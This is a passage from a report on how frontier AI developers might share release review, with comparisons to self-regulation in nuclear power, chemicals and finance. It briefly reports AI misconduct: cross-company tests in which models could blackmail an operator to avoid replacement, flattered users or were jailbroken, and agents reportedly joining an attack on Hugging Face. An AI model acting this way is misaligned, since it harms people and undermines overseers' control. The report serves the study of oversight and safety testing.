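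If evaluators found a dangerous capability, the consortium would warn other evaluators and developers, update its standards and coordinate a response, possibly a pause. Review would begin before training, rather than after a failed test as in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, so it could prevent some dangerous training runs. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, because a modest model could become dangerous through later training or better tools. Gruetzemacher and colleagues allow for other criteria but do not settle what they should be.

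They also leave open how the consortium would make decisions and who would pay for it. They consider CERN, the European physics laboratory, as one model. Its member states set budgets and broad goals, while researchers control much of the daily work. Members pay according to the size of their economies but have one vote each, and the largest contributors have mostly failed to turn their money into extra influence. That is an encouraging precedent for independence from funders, but CERN doesn't have to block its members from selling their products, as a review body for AI releases might.

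### A regulator modelled on FINRA

In July 2026, discussion turned to a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an American self-regulatory organisation like FINRA that would receive models up to thirty days before release. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) responded in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. They thought the FINRA model was reasonable but that its success would depend on details nobody had settled.

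Nguyen and colleagues were mainly concerned about funding. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, which damaged public trust in the ratings. To avoid repeating this, Nguyen and colleagues would separate three jobs. A group that takes no money from AI companies would define "safe" and "tested". The companies would pay for shared testing tools. Institutions with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations, perhaps combining RAND's knowledge of national security with the civil rights work of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit.

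Evaluators also need access to companies' models. Companies currently grant it one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements, and can refuse it. Nguyen and colleagues propose that each company promise money and access for several years in a single agreement, so that it can't quietly withdraw either. The access would include models the company uses only internally.

A body that could examine every leading company's unreleased models would be an obvious target for spies, and some of its findings would be national secrets. Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details about dangerous capabilities. They want the rules in place before the first classified finding, because governments tend to classify more and more when nobody has set limits.

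They would also have the body certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring, not just one model's test scores on one day. This fits awkwardly with a thirty-day review, because the model may keep changing afterward, so the body would need authority to reopen a case. Nguyen and colleagues accept that early evaluations will deserve only provisional confidence because the science of testing is immature. That makes it harder to justify either blocking or approving a release on the strength of one result.

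The article covers who pays and what evaluators see in much more detail than what happens when a model fails. Under Hassabis's plan, review would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of release in the United States. But a company could undergo the required review and still ignore the result, so a FINRA-style body would need a separate rule on whether a model could go on sale after a bad evaluation.

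### Who should sit on the board?

A board made up of company staff would have the most technical knowledge. Nguyen and colleagues note that expertise in testing frontier models is increasingly concentrated in the private sector. But its members would have a commercial reason to delay a competitor's model, and they might also approve one too easily in the hope of similar treatment for their own company's models. There is no reason to think these opposing biases would cancel out.

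Outsiders have no competing product to protect, but they could still depend on the companies for contracts or hope to work for them later. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want conflict-of-interest rules and stable careers for evaluators. The consortium's practice of assigning evaluators centrally would address the dependence on contracts but not the hope of a later job. Outsiders may also need more time to understand an unfamiliar system.

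Mixed boards, which include both industry and public members, are meant to combine knowledge with independence. On FINRA's board, public governors must outnumber industry representatives. Even so, the majority may not stay public-minded, because public members' interests can change over time, which Nguyen and colleagues call "composition drift". A board could guard against this by checking members' interests every year as well as when they join.

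A strict recusal rule, which requires every member with a conflict of interest to step aside, is impossible on a board of company staff. If five developers each have one member on the board, excluding everyone with a commercial interest leaves nobody to decide, while excluding only the applicant's representative leaves the decision to four competitors. The rule is fairly easy to apply on a board of outsiders, because a substitute can replace anyone who recently worked for the applicant or owns its shares.

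Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest something close to a recusal rule for mixed organisations. Members without conflicts of interest would make decisions and set standards, while those with conflicts would have only "passive" membership. On a board with five company members and six public members, the company members could answer technical questions, but only the public members would vote. This would keep much of the companies' expertise while removing their direct control. Company members could still give slanted answers, so the public members would need their own technical advisers.

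### From failed test to appeal: an invented case

The following example is invented, but most of its rules come from the proposals above. Five developers share a board on which six public members vote and the companies' representatives can only advise. On 1 March, Developer A finds that its new model can break into a well-defended test network without human help. This result triggers a review, and Developer A stops training the model and postpones its release. It notifies the board's staff, who warn the other four companies about the type of danger without revealing how Developer A built the model. Developer B has a similar model and holds it back too.

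On 20 March, A submits a safety case for releasing the model to 200 security companies. The objective is for fewer than 0.5% of misuse attempts to succeed. A argues that the model will refuse most harmful requests and that a separate monitor will stop most of the others. Its evidence is internal tests. The scope is limited to those customers for six months, after which A must submit a new case.

The board has thirty days to respond. Evaluators from two outside organisations get access to the model and the monitor on A's premises, and they also test a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. The rival companies see only a summary. The evaluators make 400 attempts to misuse the version that A wants to release. The model refuses 388, the monitor stops another nine, and three (0.75%) succeed.

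This is above A's limit, but 400 attempts are too few to establish whether the true rate is, since it could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.2% and 2.2%. To be 95% confident that it was below 0.5%, the evaluators would need about 600 attempts with no successes, or about 1,550 with three. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and resemble what real attackers would do.

On 17 April, the board rejects the safety case. It asks for a larger test and says A should start with only 20 customers. Until this point, it has made no difference whether the board is advisory or binding.

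If the board's verdict is advisory, A can release the model to all 200 companies the next day. A might hesitate if the board publishes the verdict, because customers would ask about the rejection and victims could cite it in court after an attack. If the verdict is confidential, A can ignore it with few consequences. B can also go ahead with its own model.

If the board is binding, A must hold the model back. It can appeal to three experts who took no part in the decision, similar to the arbitration panel that Alaga and Schuett suggest for a pausing agreement. The experts check whether the board followed its own rules and had evidence for each of its demands, but they don't repeat the tests. They uphold the demand for a larger test but cancel the limit of 20 customers, because the board never explained it. A improves its monitor, and three of 1,600 new attempts succeed, which just meets the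 standard. The board approves the release on 24 May.

The binding verdict has delayed A by about five weeks, but customers receive a model with a better monitor and much stronger evidence that the monitor works. If the original monitor was already good enough, most of the benefit is the evidence. B has also lost time, although its model never failed a test and its safeguards may have been better than A's from the start. A binding board would need a way for B to argue separately that it should be allowed to resume before A does.

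If the evaluators missed their deadline, an advisory board's silence wouldn't stop A, but a binding board would need a rule for what happens next. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed US framework that makes testing by CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards, compulsory before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the testing wasn't finished in time. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. A binding board that treated silence as approval would have the same weakness, and developers would have a reason to submit evidence that was slow to check. Treating silence as rejection would let a slow or understaffed board block a model indefinitely. The board could instead allow itself one extension of fixed length, after which the appeal panel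 would decide on the available evidence.

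## What have the companies set up so far?

As of 4 December 2026, no shared body could stop a frontier developer from training or releasing a model. The companies' only permanent joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, passed on warnings and published guidance. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and in September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it and Anthropic were working with Google on a new standards body.

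### The Frontier Model Forum

The four founding companies launched the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It is a non-profit funded by members' fees, and US tax law treats it as a business association rather than a charity. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, runs it under a board of members' representatives.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists one board member from each of the six companies. Four of the six worked in policy or public affairs, and none had a title that suggested control over model development. People in these roles can agree on guidance, but they would probably need colleagues' permission before promising to delay a product. The Forum's revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, which is very little for an organisation that might have to test frontier models itself.

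To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must be able to build or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum defines these as general-purpose models that outperform every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a company can be some way behind the leader and still qualify. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, applicants must also publish their guidelines for evaluating risks, support outside safety research and commit to at least three years of funding. They must show they have a safety review process that could delay or suspend a release. The company runs that process itself, and requiring it is the closest the Forum comes to being involved in release decisions.

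Most of the Forum's work is written guidance. At the end of July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed 18 short briefs and five longer technical reports on subjects such as protecting AI systems from theft and testing whether they could help with biological weapons. One brief, from May 2025, describes an emerging consensus among companies on when a model's knowledge of biology calls for further tests or stronger safeguards, but each company still decides whether its own model has reached that point. Members also signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities.

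The Forum also helps pay for research. In late 2023, its founders and several philanthropic donors set up the $12 million AI Safety Fund. The Forum has managed the fund directly since June 2025, when the original manager announced its own closure. A first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and a second gave more than $5.2 million to 11. One project produced the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions on practical problems in virus research. Companies' safety teams, regulators and academics can use it, which makes it easier to compare results from different developers.

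None of this gives the Forum authority over any particular model. Its three mandates are to identify good practice, advance research and help people share information. A company that follows the Forum's advice on how to test a model and gets an alarming result can still release the model.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to run their own safety tests on each other's models. Both published their results on 27 August. The testers used the same kind of access that software developers buy, although each company relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Most of the tests examined the models' behavior, such as whether they would deceive a supervisor or help a user do harm. They did not examine whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

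Anthropic tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) and compared them with two of its own, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It put the models in invented situations, including some in which a model could blackmail its operator to avoid being replaced. Anthropic concluded that, overall, o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to cooperate with misuse. Every model except o3 sometimes flattered users or agreed with them too readily.

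OpenAI tested the same two Claude models and found that they were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but easier to jailbreak than its own o3 and o4-mini. In a test of factual accuracy without web access, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often and gave more false answers.

Both companies reported some results that favoured their rival, which is a reason to trust the exercise. Testers from another company also use methods that the model's developer may not have tried, though two companies are too few to show how much this helps.

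The exercise had little effect on release decisions because the models tested were already public. OpenAI released GPT-5 twenty days before the results came out, and Anthropic had not tested it. Anthropic warned against treating its results as an exact comparison because it knew its own models much better than OpenAI's.

The testers also depended on a competitor for access. Wired reported on 1 August that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking the terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations, but it had no lasting obligation to do so. A permanent testing arrangement would need terms that guarantee access even during a commercial dispute.

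### How the push for a new body began

Hugging Face was attacked between 11 and 13 July 2026 and disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR's investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI paused some of its training, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September. In May, the Forum had published a brief on reporting and responding to incidents, but two safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, conducted the outside investigations.

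Hassabis published his proposal for a testing body on 14 July, before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so he probably wasn't responding to it. He suggested the body could be either a self-regulatory organisation or a partnership between government and industry. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as wanting most of the money to come from industry, because the body would need highly paid experts and large amounts of computing power. Nguyen and colleagues had this arrangement in mind when they warned about companies paying for their own supervision.

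OpenAI head Sam Altman and Microsoft head Satya Nadella praised the plan, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes as a rare response in the industry. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published detailed views on regulation in the previous five weeks, during which the US government had twice restricted or delayed access to frontier models. Their proposals were similar, but it is much easier to agree that someone should regulate AI than to agree on who can block a product.

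More than 1,200 people at frontier AI companies then signed a public statement, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the speed of automated AI research. They asked for the ability to slow down if necessary and did not call for an immediate pause. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and senior researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta.

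The letter's signatories did not all want the same thing. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred planning to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, Thinking Machines' chief scientist, wanted companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the mechanisms should take. The letter is good evidence that many people inside the companies see a coordination problem, but it does little to show which solution they would accept.

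On 12 September, Amodei set out a plan in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It had three steps:

1. Developers give third-party evaluators permanent access to check their safety measures.
2. Companies coordinate on the pace of progress.
3. Countries cooperate on AI safety worldwide.

Anthropic could take the first step alone, and Amodei committed the company to it that day. The second step needs rivals to agree, and the third needs governments. Altman supported the essay and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis said the details needed work but the direction was correct, and pointed readers to his own proposal.

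Three days later, OpenAI said publicly that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea. The talks began before the essay was published, according to unnamed people quoted in The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and the heads of Meta and Nvidia also opposed new forms of oversight.

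### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI's statement confirmed that the three companies were working on a standards body. Almost everything else known about it, including its provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), comes from people who spoke anonymously to The Information, which published its report on 24 September. Stan, who summarised the report for The Next Web, noted that the site had not independently verified the report.

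The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* says the companies planned to create SAFA without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had originally wanted to work with the government, but Stan explains that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The White House then reportedly told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved.

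*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by the journalist 李 for a Chinese financial news site, gives the fullest summary of SAFA's planned work. SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and certify independent auditors. It would also specify how companies should carry out safety promises they have already made. This could be useful because Stelling and colleagues found that many safety frameworks were vague about serious steps such as a pause. A common definition of what a promise requires would make it easier to tell when a company had broken it.

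The working group had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself or only write standards and approve the auditors who apply them. If it only approves auditors, a developer might still choose its own from the approved list. If SAFA tests models itself, it would be much closer to the body Hassabis proposed, and would need the staff and computing power he described and a budget many times larger than the Forum's.

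SAFA's role depends partly on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government centre that already tests some frontier models. Some members of the working group reportedly thought CAISI lacked the resources to do all the necessary testing and wanted SAFA to supplement it. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) adds that industry insiders doubted whether CAISI had enough technical expertise. They may be right, but companies also have an interest in being tested by an organisation they helped to design. How the two organisations would divide the work was still undecided in September.

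The group was considering several well-known people for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. The names for the senior roles included:

- **Sriram Krishnan**, a former AI policy adviser in the Trump administration
- **Arati Prabhakar**, who led the White House science office under President Biden
- **Condoleezza Rice**, a former secretary of state
- **David Friedberg**, an entrepreneur and investor

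The companies had reportedly approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive, but had not formally contacted everyone on the list. The possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano's case shows how hard it would be to find experts without conflicts of interest. He knows the subject and the government's testing centre well, but would probably have to step aside from any decision about OpenAI.

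Membership was also unsettled. SAFA would set the criteria for which models need evaluation, and the working group did not expect the first round to cover Meta or many developers of open models, though their models could be included later if they became capable enough. Some people in the industry worried that companies outside the founding group would have to follow standards they had not helped write. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create new institutions to respond to public concern. The Forum's history partly supports this objection, since the same three companies helped found it with similar aims. SAFA would add something new if it could certify auditors or test models.

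No reliable evidence shows that SAFA existed by 4 December 2026. A news aggregator reported a formal launch in October, but no company announcement or independent report supports it. The companies' reported timetable ran into early 2027, so they had not yet missed their target. Stan also noted in September that SAFA's enforcement powers had not been set out, so it is too early to say whether a developer would face any consequence for failing to meet a SAFA standard.

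### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee their compliance. The Accord has no legal force. Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had opposed other forms of oversight, may have joined because it leaves each company in charge of its own arrangements.

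The companies met administration officials on 3 December and agreed on dates for some of these steps. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports the following timetable, in which SpaceX represented xAI:

| Date | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| By 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
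| By 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for checking that models do not access computer systems in unexpected ways |
| By 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| By 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The first deadline left companies only four weeks to hire an auditor. That may be enough to sign a contract, but it gives an auditor little time to learn how a company trains and monitors its models. The 3 December statement also did not specify what an auditor should do after finding a serious problem. Since each company hires its own auditor, one might accept safeguards that another would reject. The Accord could become more of a shared arrangement if SAFA certified the auditors and gave them common standards, but the two projects had no announced connection.

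### What happened to the embedded evaluators?

Amodei promised outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" at Anthropic. With that access, they could observe how the company responds to a worrying result and examine models that only its staff use.

OpenAI announced its own arrangement about two months later. On 19 November, the blogger Zvi mentioned OpenAI's "somewhat embedded evaluators" in *AI #195*. In December, he wrote in *AI #197* that the company was allowing "at least some form of embedded evaluators". His wording suggests he thought the access fell short of full embedding. OpenAI had taken a step towards matching Anthropic's promise, but this is weak evidence that the two companies offered the same access.

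Anthropic has also asked Congress to require outside review. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an early draft that the company shared with members of Congress. Evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each large developer and have to report certain imminent dangers within 72 hours. The duty to report matters because an evaluator might otherwise be able to tell only the developer about a problem.

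### Broader pledges and standards

In November, ten AI companies and six governments signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. The companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and the French developer Mistral, promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. They also agreed to develop common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. Cohere signed even though its chief executive had attacked the American companies' plan two months earlier. He had said he supported guardrails but objected to who was writing them, so a declaration open to any company may have been easier for him to accept.

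The Appia Foundation, which OpenAI endorsed in June, is a more technical project. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says Appia will turn international standards into practical criteria that outside assessors can check. If assessors in different countries use the same criteria, a developer might not have to repeat the same evaluation for each government.

On 4 December, executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies attended King Charles III's launch of the Dumfries House Principles for AI. According to The National, the principles were not designed to shape future regulation.

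### Which functions do these arrangements perform?

The five functions described earlier make it easier to compare these efforts. The table gives their status on 4 December 2026.

| Arrangement | Status | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Operating since 2023 | Sharing information and setting common standards |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's exchange of tests | Completed in 2025 | Joint testing |
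| Hassabis's testing body | Proposed | Joint testing, with possible binding review later |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Letter published | None; it asks governments to act |
| Amodei's three steps | First step under way | None yet; the second step would require coordination between companies |
| SAFA | Planned, with no confirmed launch | Setting common standards, and possibly joint testing |
| White House Accord | Signed, with first deadlines on 31 December | Setting common standards, in a weak form |
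| Embedded evaluators | Promised by Anthropic; some form announced by OpenAI | None on their own, because each company makes its own arrangements |
| Paris call | Signed | Sharing information and setting common standards |
| Appia Foundation | Developing specifications | Setting common standards |
| Dumfries House Principles | Launched | None; they are general principles |

The binding review in the table's entry for Hassabis's body is only a possibility, because his plan did not settle whether a model would have to pass. No arrangement in the table currently provides advisory or binding review of a particular project. The US government already has some influence of this kind, and intervened twice in the summer of 2026 to restrict or delay access to frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says a proposed law requiring approval before each release would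 in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Developers have therefore begun to accept that someone outside the company can hold up a release, but they have not given that power to a body they share.

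## How well have other industries policed themselves?

Companies in nuclear power, chemicals, finance and offshore oil have supported bodies that police their own industry, often after a disaster damaged the whole industry's reputation. The results vary widely. US nuclear plants became much more reliable, but one chemical industry programme may have led its members to pollute more.

### Nuclear power

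In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. William Lee, a utility executive who helped set it up, said the industry learned from the accident that obeying regulations did not necessarily make a plant safe. It also learned, he said, that "we're all held hostage by the performance of the weakest among us" (quoted in NEI Insight, 1999). Joseph Rees used the same idea for the title of his 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*.

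The utilities also depended on each other financially. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, every reactor owner may have to contribute to compensation after a major accident at someone else's plant. Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, argues that this is why the industry set up INPO though no law required it. But a common interest in safety also gives each company a reason to rely on the others' efforts. A utility could benefit from the industry's good reputation while saving money on its own training and maintenance. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) identifies this free riding as one of the main obstacles to self-regulation.

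The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects nuclear plants using teams that include employees of other utilities. The inspectors watch people at work, compare what they see with written objectives, and recommend a remedy for each problem they record. They present their findings to the utility's chief executive at a final meeting, including any problems that earlier teams found and the plant never fixed. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5 and returns sooner to plants with poor ratings.

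INPO keeps the ratings from the public, which probably makes plant staff more willing to talk openly. But Rees describes yearly meetings at which INPO showed the industry's chief executives how each plant had scored. Ho Nieh, who chairs the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calls INPO's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (quoted in Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

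INPO cannot fine a utility or close a plant, but its findings can affect a utility's insurance. In the 1980s, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities own together, required at least one of them to share its INPO evaluations as a condition of cover. Camacho reports that insurers still refer to INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge. Devanney says that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, which would make membership mandatory in practice.

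### The warnings at Peach Bottom

INPO's dealings with the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania show how much this pressure can achieve when a company resists it. Zack Pate, INPO's president, described these dealings in a letter to a committee of the board of Philadelphia Electric, which ran the plant. Austin (1988), an executive at the company, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found the plant's performance was declining. Managers avoided confronting staff who did poor work and believed headquarters might overrule them if they tried. The inspectors returned a year later, earlier than normal, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low" and later met him privately. INPO inspected early again in October 1986, saw some improvement, and raised the rating to 4.

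Five months later, on 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because of reports that control room operators were sleeping on shift. The reports came from General Electric engineers whom the company had hired to make the operators more professional. They had complained to managers first and went to the NRC when nothing changed. In the company's investigation, witnesses described operators playing video games, fighting with rubber bands and, on one occasion, all sleeping at once.

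INPO had identified the underlying problem more than two years before the shutdown but hadn't persuaded the company to fix it. It had also raised the plant's rating just months before the NRC learned how bad things were. Even experienced inspectors can miss what happens when they aren't there, and here people who worked beside the operators every shift provided the crucial evidence.

The company kept resisting after the shutdown. INPO gave the plant another 5 in September 1987. The chief executive asked the inspectors why they were telling him about problems when the company had just reorganised. In December, the company refused INPO access to its internal investigation, and granted it only after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts.

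Pate then bypassed the executives and wrote to the board's committee in January 1988. He said that management had received ample warning, that nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held responsible, and that the company needed to bring in enough outsiders to change its culture. INPO also asked the company to send copies of the letter to its insurer, the plant's other owners and the NRC. The chief executive and the president left the company that year. In April 1989, the NRC voted 3–0 to let the plant reopen, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

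Pate's letter probably added to the pressure on the executives, but the government had ordered the plant closed nine months earlier. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC then ordered a shutdown in one case. That case would be a better example of INPO's influence than Peach Bottom, where the shutdown came before the letter.

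### How much credit does INPO deserve?

Rees concluded that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents, and the United States has had no accident like Three Mile Island since INPO began its work. But every US utility with a nuclear plant is a member, so researchers can't compare members with non-members. Serious accidents are also so rare that researchers can infer little from their absence about which safety measures worked.

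The government was acting at the same time. An industry witness credited both the industry and the government with dramatically raising their standards after Three Mile Island, in testimony to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2009). A former NRC official told Camacho that the NRC had in effect delegated some of its authority over training to INPO.

Unplanned shutdowns are more common than accidents, so they are easier to study. Camacho describes 1998 MIT research that modelled INPO's effect and found it led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This is the best evidence in INPO's favour, though utilities also had a commercial reason to improve. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, says recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), he gives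 the utilities' own staff most of the credit for the industry's progress.

INPO can fairly claim to have found problems early and spread good practice. It is much less clear that it could have done so without a regulator's backing, since Philadelphia Electric ignored INPO's advice before the NRC closed the plant and for some time afterwards.

The next few years may provide a better test. The NRC plans to reduce its inspections, partly because Nieh believes the industry's own safety culture is strong. Only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors has joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Several of the others told Camacho they might join later, and one said it was too early to commit to rules designed for large conventional reactors.

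### Chemicals

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and polls showed that most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies. The industry's US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

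Responsible Care contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. Its pollution code, for example, required companies to keep reducing waste without specifying by how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. A board member of the association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

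King and Lenox tested whether this was enough to change behaviour. They studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions figures that US plants must report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and the kind of chemicals it made, and counted a plant as dirtier than its peers if it emitted more than predicted.

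King and Lenox found that companies in Responsible Care were dirtier than similar companies outside it, and improved more slowly relative to their peers. The slower improvement was statistically significant in their simpler models, but not once they controlled for lasting differences between companies. That stricter test can only detect an effect from companies that joined or left during the period. They were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, and more confident that it did no good.

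The chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and progress sped up after Responsible Care began. But the faster progress came from companies outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to those companies.

Companies that pollute heavily may be more likely to join a programme like Responsible Care, which makes it hard to tell whether membership changes anything. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, a study of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to solve this problem by looking for factors that made a company more likely to participate but should not otherwise have affected a plant's pollution. One was whether the company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

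They estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase is equivalent to losing three to four years of progress. The estimate depends on the assumption that companies that joined the association early did not differ in some other way that affected their pollution. If they did, part of the 15.9% could reflect that difference.

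The same researchers reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that participation prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. Matching participating plants with similar ones outside the programme gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants. Both methods showed a benefit, but its size is very uncertain.

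A likely reason for the contrast is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. Responsible Care may have helped companies do things that were already in their interest. AI developers might likewise welcome help protecting their models from theft, but resist a delay that mainly protects the public.

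### What did outside certification change?

King and Lenox thought that self-regulation might need "informed outsiders" to check on members and penalise those that failed. The chemical industry adopted part of this idea in 2005, when its Responsible Care programme began requiring members to obtain certification from an independent third party.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically detectable effect from certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents either.

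Certification may have had an effect too small for these studies to detect. If the programme had already prevented many accidents, the remaining ones may also have been harder to prevent. But the results are a warning for AI developers that plan to rely on outside auditors. A certifier can confirm that a company has a process for reducing pollution without checking that pollution has gone down. Similarly, an auditor could confirm that an AI developer has a process for reviewing releases without checking that the reviews make releases safer.

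### Finance

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) has much more power over its members. Federal law requires nearly all US firms that trade securities for the public to join, so a firm can't avoid FINRA's rules by leaving. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves those rules and can overturn FINRA's penalties, which gives FINRA legal authority and gives firms some protection against its misuse.

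FINRA's board has 22 seats, with 11 for public members, 10 for the industry and one for the chief executive. Public members may not have a material business relationship with a brokerage firm. Some industry seats are reserved by firm size, including three for small firms and three for large ones, which makes it harder for the biggest companies to dominate. The public members hold half the seats, so they can block an industry proposal but need one more vote to pass their own.

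FINRA punishes individuals far more often than it expels firms. Its *Key Statistics* lists 730 new disciplinary actions in 2024. That year FINRA barred 182 individuals from the industry, expelled four firms, and suspended another four. It also ordered $75.6 million in fines and repayment of improper profits, and $24 million in compensation for customers. InvestmentNews' *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount growth as dual registration dominates* puts its membership at 3,249 firms at the end of 2024, so it expelled about one firm in 800.

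The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 552 in 2024, but found that total penalties, including compensation, rose from $87 million to $154 million (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). Its 2024 count is lower than FINRA's because the firm counted cases differently.

FINRA also tries to avoid depending on fines for income. Its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* explains that FINRA budgets for no income from fines, does not base staff pay on them, and needs board approval to spend the money. FINRA may use fines only for certain purposes, such as improving its technology or educating investors. An AI review body with the power to fine its members would need similar rules, or members could suspect it of punishing them to raise money.

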